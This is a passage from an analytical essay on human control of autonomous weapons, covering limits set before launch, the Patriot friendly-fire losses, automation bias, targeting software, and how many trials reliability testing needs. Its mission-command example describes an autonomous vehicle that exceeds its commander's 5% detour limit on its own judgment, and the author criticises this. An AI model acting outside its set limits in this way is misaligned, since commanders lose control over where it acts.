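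Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations cover what eventually happens. Devitt replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited, so an army could restrict them to the few functions that it can plan for. This answers only half of the problem, because an army can limit what its weapon does but the directive does not limit where farmers drive. A doctor or relative at the bedside may also notice when a care directive does not fit, whereas an off-the-loop weapon has nobody beside it to notice such a mistake.

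Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same title, *Meaningful Human Command*, for a looser arrangement. They start from mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how within set bounds. A machine would become such a subordinate and could pass parts of its task to other machines. Devitt wants people to work through the machine's possible actions beforehand, but Hepworth and colleagues would shape its choices through constraints and preferences, without trying to predict every action.

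Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and a detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, then takes the detour anyway. When contact returns, the commander approves. They present this as the sort of initiative a good human subordinate would show.

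For an ambulance, it is. But suppose the commander in the valley orders a weapon to destroy the column within one hour, the column is late, and the radio link is dead. A weapon built on the same principle might go on searching, because its purpose was to destroy the column. If a machine may set a limit aside to serve the mission, that limit no longer narrows what the machine can do, and Wood's argument fails. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to stay within certified bounds, so they could make some limits absolute, but in their own example the machine sets a limit aside to serve its purpose.

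American policy takes the opposite position. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) interprets the Pentagon's rule on breaking off engagements to mean that a weapon that cannot finish within its limits may not continue "under a broader intent". Deveraux notes that this burdens units with poor communications, but those units are also the least able to correct a weapon that has exceeded its limits.

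### Control over a weapon's whole life

Many people set a weapon's limits, which suggests looking for control across all of them. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that detects enemy fighters in a vehicle fifteen seconds before the vehicle enters a residential area. The drone asks its operator for permission to strike. With one second left and the operator still deliberating, it fires, and six noncombatants die. The public then argues about whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco would also ask about the developers who set the limits on the drone's behaviour, and about the campaign planner who brought the drone into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. A planner who keeps such a weapon over open sea or empty desert may protect more civilians than an operator who has fifteen seconds to decide.

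Australia has described its system of control in similar terms. Devitt summarises it as a series of stages: law, policy and design; testing and training; strategic guidance; the decision to deploy; and the decision to employ the weapon. The system includes an auditable record of decisions at every stage, which can show who knew about the harvesters and whether they told anyone.

Trabucco cautions, however, that the stages together do not necessarily amount to meaningful control. For example, they would not in the valley if the engineer never told the commander about the harvesters.

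Deveraux is less cautious, and holds that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and choose when and where to use them. Deveraux would redefine the loop to include all of this, but then no weapon could count as outside human control, and the standard would be useless for choosing between weapons. Even if an army scattered mines from the air and forgot where they fell, the mines would count as under human control because people had designed them and chosen to drop them.

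The practical side of Deveraux's proposal is more helpful. Trained and certified staff would complete a checklist before each use, setting flight paths, areas of attack, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. One of the monograph's examples shows that a target description can cover more than the intended targets. Drones wait above a road that the enemy needs for ammunition and fuel, and may attack any group of three or more vehicles. Three families fleeing in three cars would fit that description. Deveraux suggests adding time restrictions, but whether families take that road may depend on what happens after the drones are in place.

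### When the facts change after launch

The families on the road illustrate the hardest objection to limits set in advance. People set a limit based on what they know at the time, and that knowledge may be out of date when the weapon attacks. For some changes, people can calculate how much the delay matters.

Suppose that farm vehicles enter the valley at random, at an average rate of 0.1 an hour, or one every ten hours. Divide a mission of *T* hours into a great many short moments. In each moment the chance of an arrival is tiny, and earlier moments make no difference to it. The chance that every moment passes without an arrival is then e^(−0.1*T*), so the chance that at least one vehicle arrives is

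1 − e^(−0.1*T*).

The weapon may not attack every vehicle that arrives. If it would attack one in five, dangerous arrivals happen at a fifth of the overall arrival rate, or 0.02 an hour, and the same formula applies.

| Time the weapon is active | Chance that a farm vehicle arrives | Chance that the weapon attacks one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 9.5% | 2% |
| 8 hours | 55% | 15% |
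| 24 hours | 91% | 38% |

For short missions, the risk of an arrival grows almost in proportion to time. Over a day, an arrival is likely, so a commander who assumes the valley will stay empty will probably be wrong.

The formula can also be used to set a time limit. A commander who will accept a chance *p* of an arrival can leave the weapon active for −ln(1 − *p*)/0.1 hours, which is about six minutes for a 1% chance and about half an hour for 5%. If only a tenth as many vehicles move at night, the six minutes become an hour, which quantifies the benefit of Wood's advice to attack in the dark. Better recognition also extends the limit, since a weapon that attacks half as many of the harvesters it meets can stay active twice as long for the same risk to farmers.

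The danger therefore depends on the rate multiplied by the time. The Cold War CAPTOR mine lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a torpedo at them, but did not react to surface ships. It could wait far longer than an hour with little danger to civilians, because submarines rarely carry them. The American LOCAAS, a small flying munition of the 1990s and after, was meant to hunt vehicles on land, where civilians are common. Its developers tested it successfully, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wrote CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). In a passage that Deveraux quotes, he explains that officials feared unintended attacks, especially "as the search area expanded or the duration of the mission was extended". A larger area usually raises the rate, and a longer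 mission increases the time.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed rate of 0.1 vehicles an hour. Farmers don't arrive independently of one another. They start work when the crop is dry, and shelling can put a whole village on the road at once. If a patrol counted vehicles in a quiet week and the true rate on the day of the attack is one an hour, the chance of an arrival within the hour is 63%, not 9.5%. Over five minutes, the chance at that higher rate is only 8%. A short limit therefore protects civilians even when the commander has misjudged the traffic. Other changes that the weapon cannot detect, such as a crew's attempt to surrender, add to the total risk.

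Breaking a mission into shorter ones helps if someone checks the valley before each release. Twelve five-minute attacks still expose the valley for a full hour, with the same 9.5% chance that a vehicle arrives while a weapon is active. But with the checks, a farmer who has driven in is at risk for at most five minutes, rather than for the rest of the hour. The commander can also stop if the checks show more traffic than expected. This is a practical reason for Roff and Moyes's demand that a person order each new attack.

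Another remedy is to make the limits adjustable. The magazine War on the Rocks describes networked anti-vehicle mines that an army can switch off remotely, for instance to let its own troops cross. If someone is watching the minefield, the relevant delay is the time that person needs to notice a civilian and send the signal, which may be much shorter than the life of the mine. But the enemy may jam the signal, so an army that relies on it also needs a short timer.

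### Control of the weapon and control of the outcome

Wood replies that nobody fully controls outcomes. People control their tools and the processes they set in motion, and almost everything they do carries some risk that they cannot remove. Wood imagines a soldier who knows that a weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank and uses it at night as a precaution, but the weapon still hits a bulldozer. In Wood's view, the weapon was under meaningful human control throughout.

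This is persuasive as a claim about responsibility. The soldier knew the risk and accepted it, and cannot shift the blame to the machine. But the same reasoning applies to a competent commander who sets limits, knows all the figures in the table, and leaves the weapon active for 24 hours, foreseeing that a farmer will probably drive into the valley. The weapon is under control by Wood's standard, just like the rifle fired into the air. Wood would condemn the attack on other grounds, such as the duty to distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Control in this sense establishes who is responsible if the farmer is killed, but does little to prevent the death. Using human control to protect civilians requires a further rule about how much may change while the weapon is active.

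Some critics would not accept any such rule. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) concludes that states should prohibit all out-of-the-loop weapons, though it would permit some that a person supervises. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find it deeply problematic to let a weapon operate among civilians without human restraint, but they allow exceptions for missile defence and very limited surroundings.

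Wood's case is also strongest in such surroundings. If a patrol has just found the fields empty and the weapon is active for five minutes, the commander's knowledge is nearly as fresh as that of the soldier with the grenade, and it is reasonable to say that the limits give the commander meaningful control over the attack. If the weapon is active for a day, the limits do not give that control, because the valley will probably change after the commander approves the attack. The hour falls between these cases, with about one chance in ten that a farmer arrives, and someone has to decide before the aircraft takes off whether stopping this column is worth that risk.

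## Does watching the machine give people more control?

Suppose the army adds a radio link to the anti-tank weapon, so that an operator must approve each strike. If a farmer drives into the valley after the weapon's release, the operator might notice. But an operator who approves whatever the weapon recommends gives the farmer no protection, and a commander may set looser limits because someone is supposedly watching. Whether supervision improves on limits set in advance depends on how well people supervise weapons in practice. In some of the best-documented failures, Patriot batteries with trained crews at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

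### Two aircraft in 2003

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. They sent the coded signal that prompts a friendly aircraft to identify itself, and got no reply. They fired, killing both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide.

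The crew could check very little in that minute. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery's equipment did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked information about the wider airspace. Patriot displays the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review, so the crew saw a symbol for a missile.

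The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft because its flight path was changing. But the Army had trained crews to fire early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence and concluded the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

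Official sources give different figures for the time available. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of why its crews had supervised Patriot so poorly. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but even a full minute is of limited use to a crew that can barely reach anyone who knows more.

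After the Tornado was shot down, commanders kept the launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave people another chance to check the target. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

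The second look put a human decision between the computer and the launch, but the person making it either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army taught them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified another difficulty, which was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. During thirty days of war, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. In fact, two of the eleven American engagements hit friendly aircraft. Even when a system classifies almost every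 aircraft correctly, its operators have reason to doubt each missile report, but Patriot crews had learned to trust these reports.

### Mistakes without automated targeting

People also kill the wrong people when no computer selects the target. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people aboard. The GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the pilots tried and failed to identify the helicopters electronically. Each pilot then made a single visual pass, probably too fast and too far away to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The other pilot could not confirm this but did not say so.

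The F-15 pilots had far more freedom to check than the Patriot crews. Officials told the GAO that the helicopters threatened nobody and that there was no need for haste. The crew of the radar aircraft controlling the area knew that Black Hawks were flying there, and an officer aboard had the authority to stop the attack. The pilots twice told the crew about their unidentified contacts, but nobody mentioned the Black Hawks.

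Five years later, the people who chose a target had even more time. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had intended to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, and an officer had worked out its position from its street address. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that this method was unsuitable for aiming bombs and that the databases used to check targets did not contain the embassy's current location. China rejected this explanation. If Tenet's account is right, several layers of review added little because the reviewers relied on the same faulty information.

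So neither removing the computer nor adding more people solves the problem. The crew of the radar aircraft knew about the helicopters, and anyone who had recently visited the embassy knew where it was. Another reviewer would have helped only by contributing such knowledge.

Distrusting the machine can also kill people. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Psychologists call this *algorithm aversion*, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence for it. The opposite error is *automation bias*, accepting a machine's output without checking it enough.

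Accidents cannot show how common either error is, because investigators study the false alarms that crews acted on but rarely the ones they correctly ignored.

### What experiments find

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

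People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They were more likely to switch when the images were harder, and less likely if they had done well in practice. Describing an algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. People with the least background in AI relied on the algorithm least. Reliance peaked among those with a moderate background, then declined and levelled off as background increased. Someone who has used a few AI tools may therefore be a less careful supervisor than either a novice or an expert.

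The 23% includes people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not a rate of automation bias. Some deference was also sensible, because in practice rounds without time pressure people identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five correctly, barely better than tossing a coin. But the advice must often have matched people's first answer, so they probably switched in well over 23% of the rounds in which it contradicted them.

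In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. This is encouraging because many of them will become officers who use such systems, and their courses include working with AI.

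It does not show that the courses made the difference. The academy selects its students, fewer than half of those contacted completed the survey, and the public had taken the test at least two years earlier, before many people had much experience of chatbots. The test also took a median of twelve minutes, whereas a Patriot crew may watch a screen for days before anything happens. The Army general who commissioned Hawley's study described this as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

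People may supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A person who has watched a system be right a thousand times has little reason to check it closely the next time. An operator's approval may therefore add less as the anti-tank weapon becomes more reliable.

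### Recommended targets in recent wars

Patriot crews usually judge one track at a time, but decision-support systems can send people hundreds of recommendations. Little public evidence exists on how carefully people review them.

In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about twenty seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If those figures are right, the review could catch few of the errors, because twenty seconds is too short to re-examine the intelligence about a person.

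The Israeli military has officially denied using AI to identify militants. It described its software as a tool for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. Even if they are right, each analyst has more errors to catch if commanders accept lower confidence.

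American sources give more figures for speed than for error. Before 2026, a team of twenty using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven increased the number of targets they could approve in an hour from 30 to as many as 80. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and struck thousands of targets.

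None of these figures includes how often people rejected a recommendation or how often an approved target turned out to be wrong. Without both, fast approval could mean that the recommendations were good or that nobody checked them properly. Wood's concern that people offload their will onto such software therefore remains untested in war.

### Measuring the operator's contribution

If an army did record its operators' decisions, it could estimate how much difference they make. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For an event whose possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event with a certain outcome has an entropy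 of 0.

Let *Y* be the machine's recommendation and *Z* the final action, to strike or not. The human share of responsibility is then

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known, which in this model can come only from the person. The score is 0 if the recommendation fully determines the action and 1 if it makes no difference.

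Suppose the machine recommends a strike in half of all cases. An operator who always agrees leaves no uncertainty once the recommendation is known, and scores 0. Another operator reverses one recommendation in ten, in both directions. Strikes still happen half the time, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, there is a 90% chance that the operator follows it and a 10% chance of a reversal, so

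*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and the score is about 0.47. The same method gives scores for other operators:

| What the operator does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always follows the recommendation | 0 |
| Vetoes one recommended strike in ten, never adds a strike | 0.24 |
| Reverses one recommendation in ten, in both directions | 0.47 |
| Ignores the recommendation and tosses a coin | 1 |
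| Always does the opposite | 0 |

The formula does not account for why the operator reverses a recommendation. Someone who spots the harvesters and someone who rolls a ten-sided die both score 0.47 if they reverse equally often, and someone who tosses a coin gets the maximum score. A score of 0 does not prove carelessness either, since an operator might study every recommendation closely and approve them all after finding them correct. The formula measures influence on the action, but meaningful control also requires judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would want to know what the careful operator would have done if the machine had been wrong, and a record of agreement cannot show that.

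Douer and Meyer use the measure to criticise policies that merely require a person in the loop. In their model of a weapon, the operator makes the final decision whether in or on the loop. The only difference is that an operator in the loop can stop an attack by doing nothing, while one on the loop must act to stop it. The human share is still often low. They assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and gives more weight to the output of a better machine.

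Suppose tanks and harvesters are equally common, the machine classifies 99 in 100 correctly, the operator working alone gets 90 in 100 right, and their errors are independent. The machine classifies an object as a tank, but the operator sees a harvester. The machine's classification alone would put the odds at 99 to 1 for a tank, and the operator's judgement alone would put them at 9 to 1 for a harvester. Combined, the odds are 11 to 1 for a tank. If firing at a harvester and sparing a tank were equally bad mistakes, the operator should defer to the machine, even though this would mean firing at a harvester in one in twelve such disagreements.

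But killing a farmer is worse than letting a tank pass, and if it is more than eleven times as bad, the operator should veto the strike. A less accurate person can therefore make a very accurate weapon safer if they have separate information and use it mainly to stop attacks. If the operator's screen shows only the weapon's classification, the operator's errors are no longer independent of the weapon's, and the calculation no longer holds.

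Douer and Meyer assume that the pattern of targets, machine outputs and human choices stays stable over time, and they caution against relying on exact scores when it does not. In war, this pattern will often change. An operator who vetoed one strike in ten last month may approve every strike during a week of heavy fighting.

### Training, time and better displays

The accidents of 2003 might show only that the Army supervised Patriot badly. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened. The Defense Science Board recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*,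 likewise hold that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and procedures.

The Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, added oversight to firing decisions, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley, who had once been more optimistic, reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

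An earlier test offers mixed evidence on whether better design helps. In 2006 the Army tried new Patriot software and a new command centre meant to give crews a fuller picture of the airspace. Hawley reported that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". But the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the test is only weak evidence of what well-prepared crews could do with the new design.

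Hawley doubts that training alone can be enough. People are poor at staying alert when almost nothing happens, and simulators cannot easily reproduce the rare situations where intervention matters most. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. If a display shows only the machine's conclusion, even a well-trained operator cannot see the evidence behind it.

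More time would probably have saved the Tornado, but delay can also prevent crews from intercepting a missile. After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule practically removed Patriot from the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, which Hawley regards as luck.

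Crews still face this kind of pressure. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic, and describes the added stress on the crew when a volley of Houthi drones and missiles arrived earlier than expected.

The anti-tank weapon is easier to supervise than missile defence, because the army can usually wait for approval. An operator with a live camera picture, thirty seconds and a working link would add real control, because they could recognise a harvester that the weapon's sensors had confused with a tank and could save the farmer who arrives late. An operator would add very little if they saw only an icon marked "tank" at the end of a long shift in which every icon had been correct. An army that can offer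 only this weaker supervision would probably protect farmers better by sending a patrol to check the fields and switching the weapon off after five minutes.

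## How reliable must the weapon be, and can tests show it?

Limits set before launch protect farmers only if the weapon seldom attacks the farm vehicles it meets. The calculation for the valley assumed that the weapon attacks one in five, which gave a 2% risk over an hour. An army that wanted the same risk over 24 hours would need a weapon that attacks no more than one in 120, a rate 24 times lower. Someone has to decide what rate is acceptable, and testers have to find out whether the weapon achieves it.

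### Three ways to fail

The anti-tank weapon may not work at all, perhaps because its battery is dead. It may work but let a tank pass. Or it may strike something the law protects, such as a harvester. In the first two cases, the army misses a target, and soldiers who were relying on the weapon may die. In the third, the weapon kills people nobody had the right to attack.

A single reliability figure can hide how often a weapon attacks things that aren't targets. Suppose testers drive tanks past two weapons 900 times and harvesters 100 times. Weapon A strikes 850 of the tanks and none of the harvesters, while weapon B strikes all the tanks and 50 of the harvesters. Both are right 95% of the time, but B attacks half the harvesters. If the testers had used only tanks, B would have looked more reliable.

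Counting destroyed tanks can also mislead. *Twenty seconds to comply* (Sparrow, 2015) describes how tank crews usually surrender by reversing the turret, opening the hatches and climbing out. The law then protects them, but a weapon that relies on radar, microphones and vibration sensors would still detect a tank. A tester who scores every strike on a tank as a success would therefore include strikes on surrendering crews.

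In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), Wood doubts that any weapon has one reliability score. Even if jamming is the only failure counted, a rifle fails more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. Wood would therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task, place and user.

Wood also distinguishes unreliability from "predictable misbehavior". An anti-radiation missile usually homes in on the strongest radio source within its view, so it may hit a civilian transmitter if someone fires it where one is present. Wood fairly blames the user, but testers should still record the strike. If they dismissed every such case as user error, the missile's record would not show how many civilian transmitters it had destroyed.

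### How many trials it takes

Suppose testers want to show that the weapon attacks fewer than one harvester in 100. They remove the explosive charge and drive harvesters past the sensors. If the true failure rate is *p*, the weapon gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the testers choose *n* so that a weapon with failure rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

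*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

rounded up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For small *p*, the number of failure-free passes needed is close to 3/*p*. The 3 comes from the confidence level, and *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a study of self-driving cars, puts the factor at up to 9.21 when testers want much stronger evidence. The 24-hour mission, with its limit of one in 120, needs 358 failure-free passes. An army with a few harvesters could complete them in weeks.

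A good weapon can easily fail such a test. If it attacks one harvester in 200, half the 1-in-100 limit, it has only a 22% chance of making 299 passes without a mistake. One mistake raises the requirement to 473 passes. To give this weapon about a four-in-five chance of success, a test needs roughly 1,900 passes and must allow up to a dozen mistakes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore has testers fix in advance the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

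In a test at 95% confidence, a weapon exactly at the limit would pass by luck one time in twenty, so a manufacturer that submitted twenty such designs could expect one to pass. Passing the test does not mean there is a 95% chance that the weapon is good enough.

Makers of self-driving cars must do the same calculation with far larger numbers. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* estimates that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. Showing that a self-driving car does no worse would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), concluded that test-driving alone could not supply the evidence. Weapon testers, by contrast, can drive a harvester past the sensors whenever they like instead of waiting for a rare accident.

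### Independent and realistic trials

The formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred passes by one harvester on one dry afternoon would satisfy neither condition. Suppose the testers instead hold ten sessions of 30 passes, and results within a session have a correlation of 0.2 because they share the same soil and machine. A standard correction from survey statistics divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent trials. A perfect record in 44 trials rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 15. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats the problem more formally. In its self-driving scenario, an assessor who starts with enough doubt about independence gains no confidence, however many trials are run.

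To make the trials representative, testers must mix vehicles, soils and weather in the proportions the weapon will meet, or test each combination separately. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real use. Testing five kinds of farm vehicle on four kinds of ground would take 20 × 299, or 5,980, passes to support the 1-in-100 claim for every combination. However many trials testers run, they will not cover conditions that nobody thought to test.

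Reliability calculations based on trials also assume "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list. A software update to the weapon could therefore force testers to start again. A follow-up in the same discussion still defends the calculation, because it exposes claims that would be too optimistic even in the best conditions. For example, 500 trials without a failure are too few to show a failure rate of one in 10,000, however good the trials were.

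Figures about training data cannot replace test results, because a commander cannot work out from them how often a weapon will pick the wrong target. The maker of the South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these images, played as video, would last less than ten hours. They allow that the developers probably chose the images with care, but question whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill people.

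Testers sometimes need fewer trials if they already have good evidence about the design. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method that combines such evidence with test results and makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with both. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any field trials, that the weapon attacks fewer than one harvester in 10,000. They then need 76 failure-free passes to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. If they are only 50% confident at the start, they need 296, almost as many as the 299 required without prior evidence. The reduction in trials depends on the engineers' initial confidence, and the people who built the weapon have a motive to overstate it.

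Simulation is most useful for finding failures that testers can then try to reproduce in a field. A computer can run 30,000 passes overnight and include combinations that testers could rarely arrange, such as a harvester towing a trailer through mud in a thunderstorm. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that simulation may make sufficient testing feasible where people have high confidence that it is realistic. But a simulated harvester shakes the ground only as the programmers think a real one would. If they are wrong, all 30,000 runs contain the same error, and the formula gives a failure rate for the simulator, not the weapon. To support a claim about the real weapon, testers need enough real passes to check the simulator.

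### One sensor in two valleys

Suppose the testers know the sensor's exact error rates, and it detects 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. The share of its alarms that are correct still depends on the ratio of tanks to other objects in the valley.

If one object in 100 is a tank, then 10,000 objects include 100 tanks and 9,900 other things. The sensor flags 95 of the tanks and 99 of the others, so only 95 of its 194 alarms, or 49%, are correct. If half the objects are tanks, it flags 4,750 tanks and 50 others, and 99% of its alarms are correct. In general, if a share *q* of the objects are tanks, the correct share of alarms is

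0.95*q* / (0.95*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)).

| Tanks among the objects | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

A commander might reasonably trust the weapon after hearing that 99% of its strikes in a desert battle hit tanks, then find that half its strikes in a busy farming valley hit something else.

The percentage of correct strikes can also make the weapon look better than it is. If the enemy sends more tanks into the valley, that percentage rises, but the weapon hits just as many farmers. Testers can supply only the weapon's error rate, so the commander still has to count the tanks and farmers passing through.

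### As good as what?

Many proposals compare the weapon with a soldier. Sparrow, writing about whether robots can recognise surrender, distinguishes two versions of this standard. A robot might have to recognise surrender as well as soldiers actually do, or as well as they would if they made every reasonable effort to check. Sparrow argues that those who judge by consequences should accept the first version, because using robots that meet it will reduce the evils of war. Those who think in terms of rights and duties should insist on at least the second, because an army owes surrendering soldiers no less when it sends a robot.

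Sparrow also considers a third standard, near-perfection. The arguments for it are that machines have no obvious upper limit on how well they can recognise things, and that people who have surrendered have a right to complete protection. But Sparrow concedes that nobody can demonstrate perfect reliability. This follows from the formula for trials, since the number required grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

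Comparing the weapon with soldiers is difficult in practice because an army rarely knows how often its soldiers make this mistake. To find out, it would have to put them through the same trials, tired and under pressure. Comparing error rates also ignores the number of attacks. A weapon that errs half as often per attack as a soldier but attacks ten times as often will strike five times as many harvesters.

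Wood thinks we should compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than machines directly with people, because people maintain, prepare and deploy the machines. This comparison points towards a different standard, the best weapon available for the attack, which fits the legal duty to choose means that keep civilian harm low. If the alternative is to shell the whole valley, a weapon that attacks one harvester in 100 may be much safer. But if a missile team with a camera could stop the column, the autonomous weapon might be the wrong choice even though it outperforms the average soldier.

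But the best available weapon may still be a bad one, and an army that never buys anything better keeps its own standard low. An absolute limit would avoid this, though any particular number would be somewhat arbitrary. The rule of proportionality doesn't supply a number, because the harm it permits varies with the military advantage.

For a single attack, the most sensible standard is the best available weapon, provided that the commander also considers not attacking. An absolute limit on errors is also needed over a whole war. One commander might accept a 2% risk of striking a farm vehicle, but an army that releases 10,000 weapons with that risk should expect to strike about 200 farm vehicles.

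### Certification instead of control

In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Cummings (2019) proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy and the loss of the two Black Hawks as evidence that human control often fails. Cummings argues that people do better when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions.

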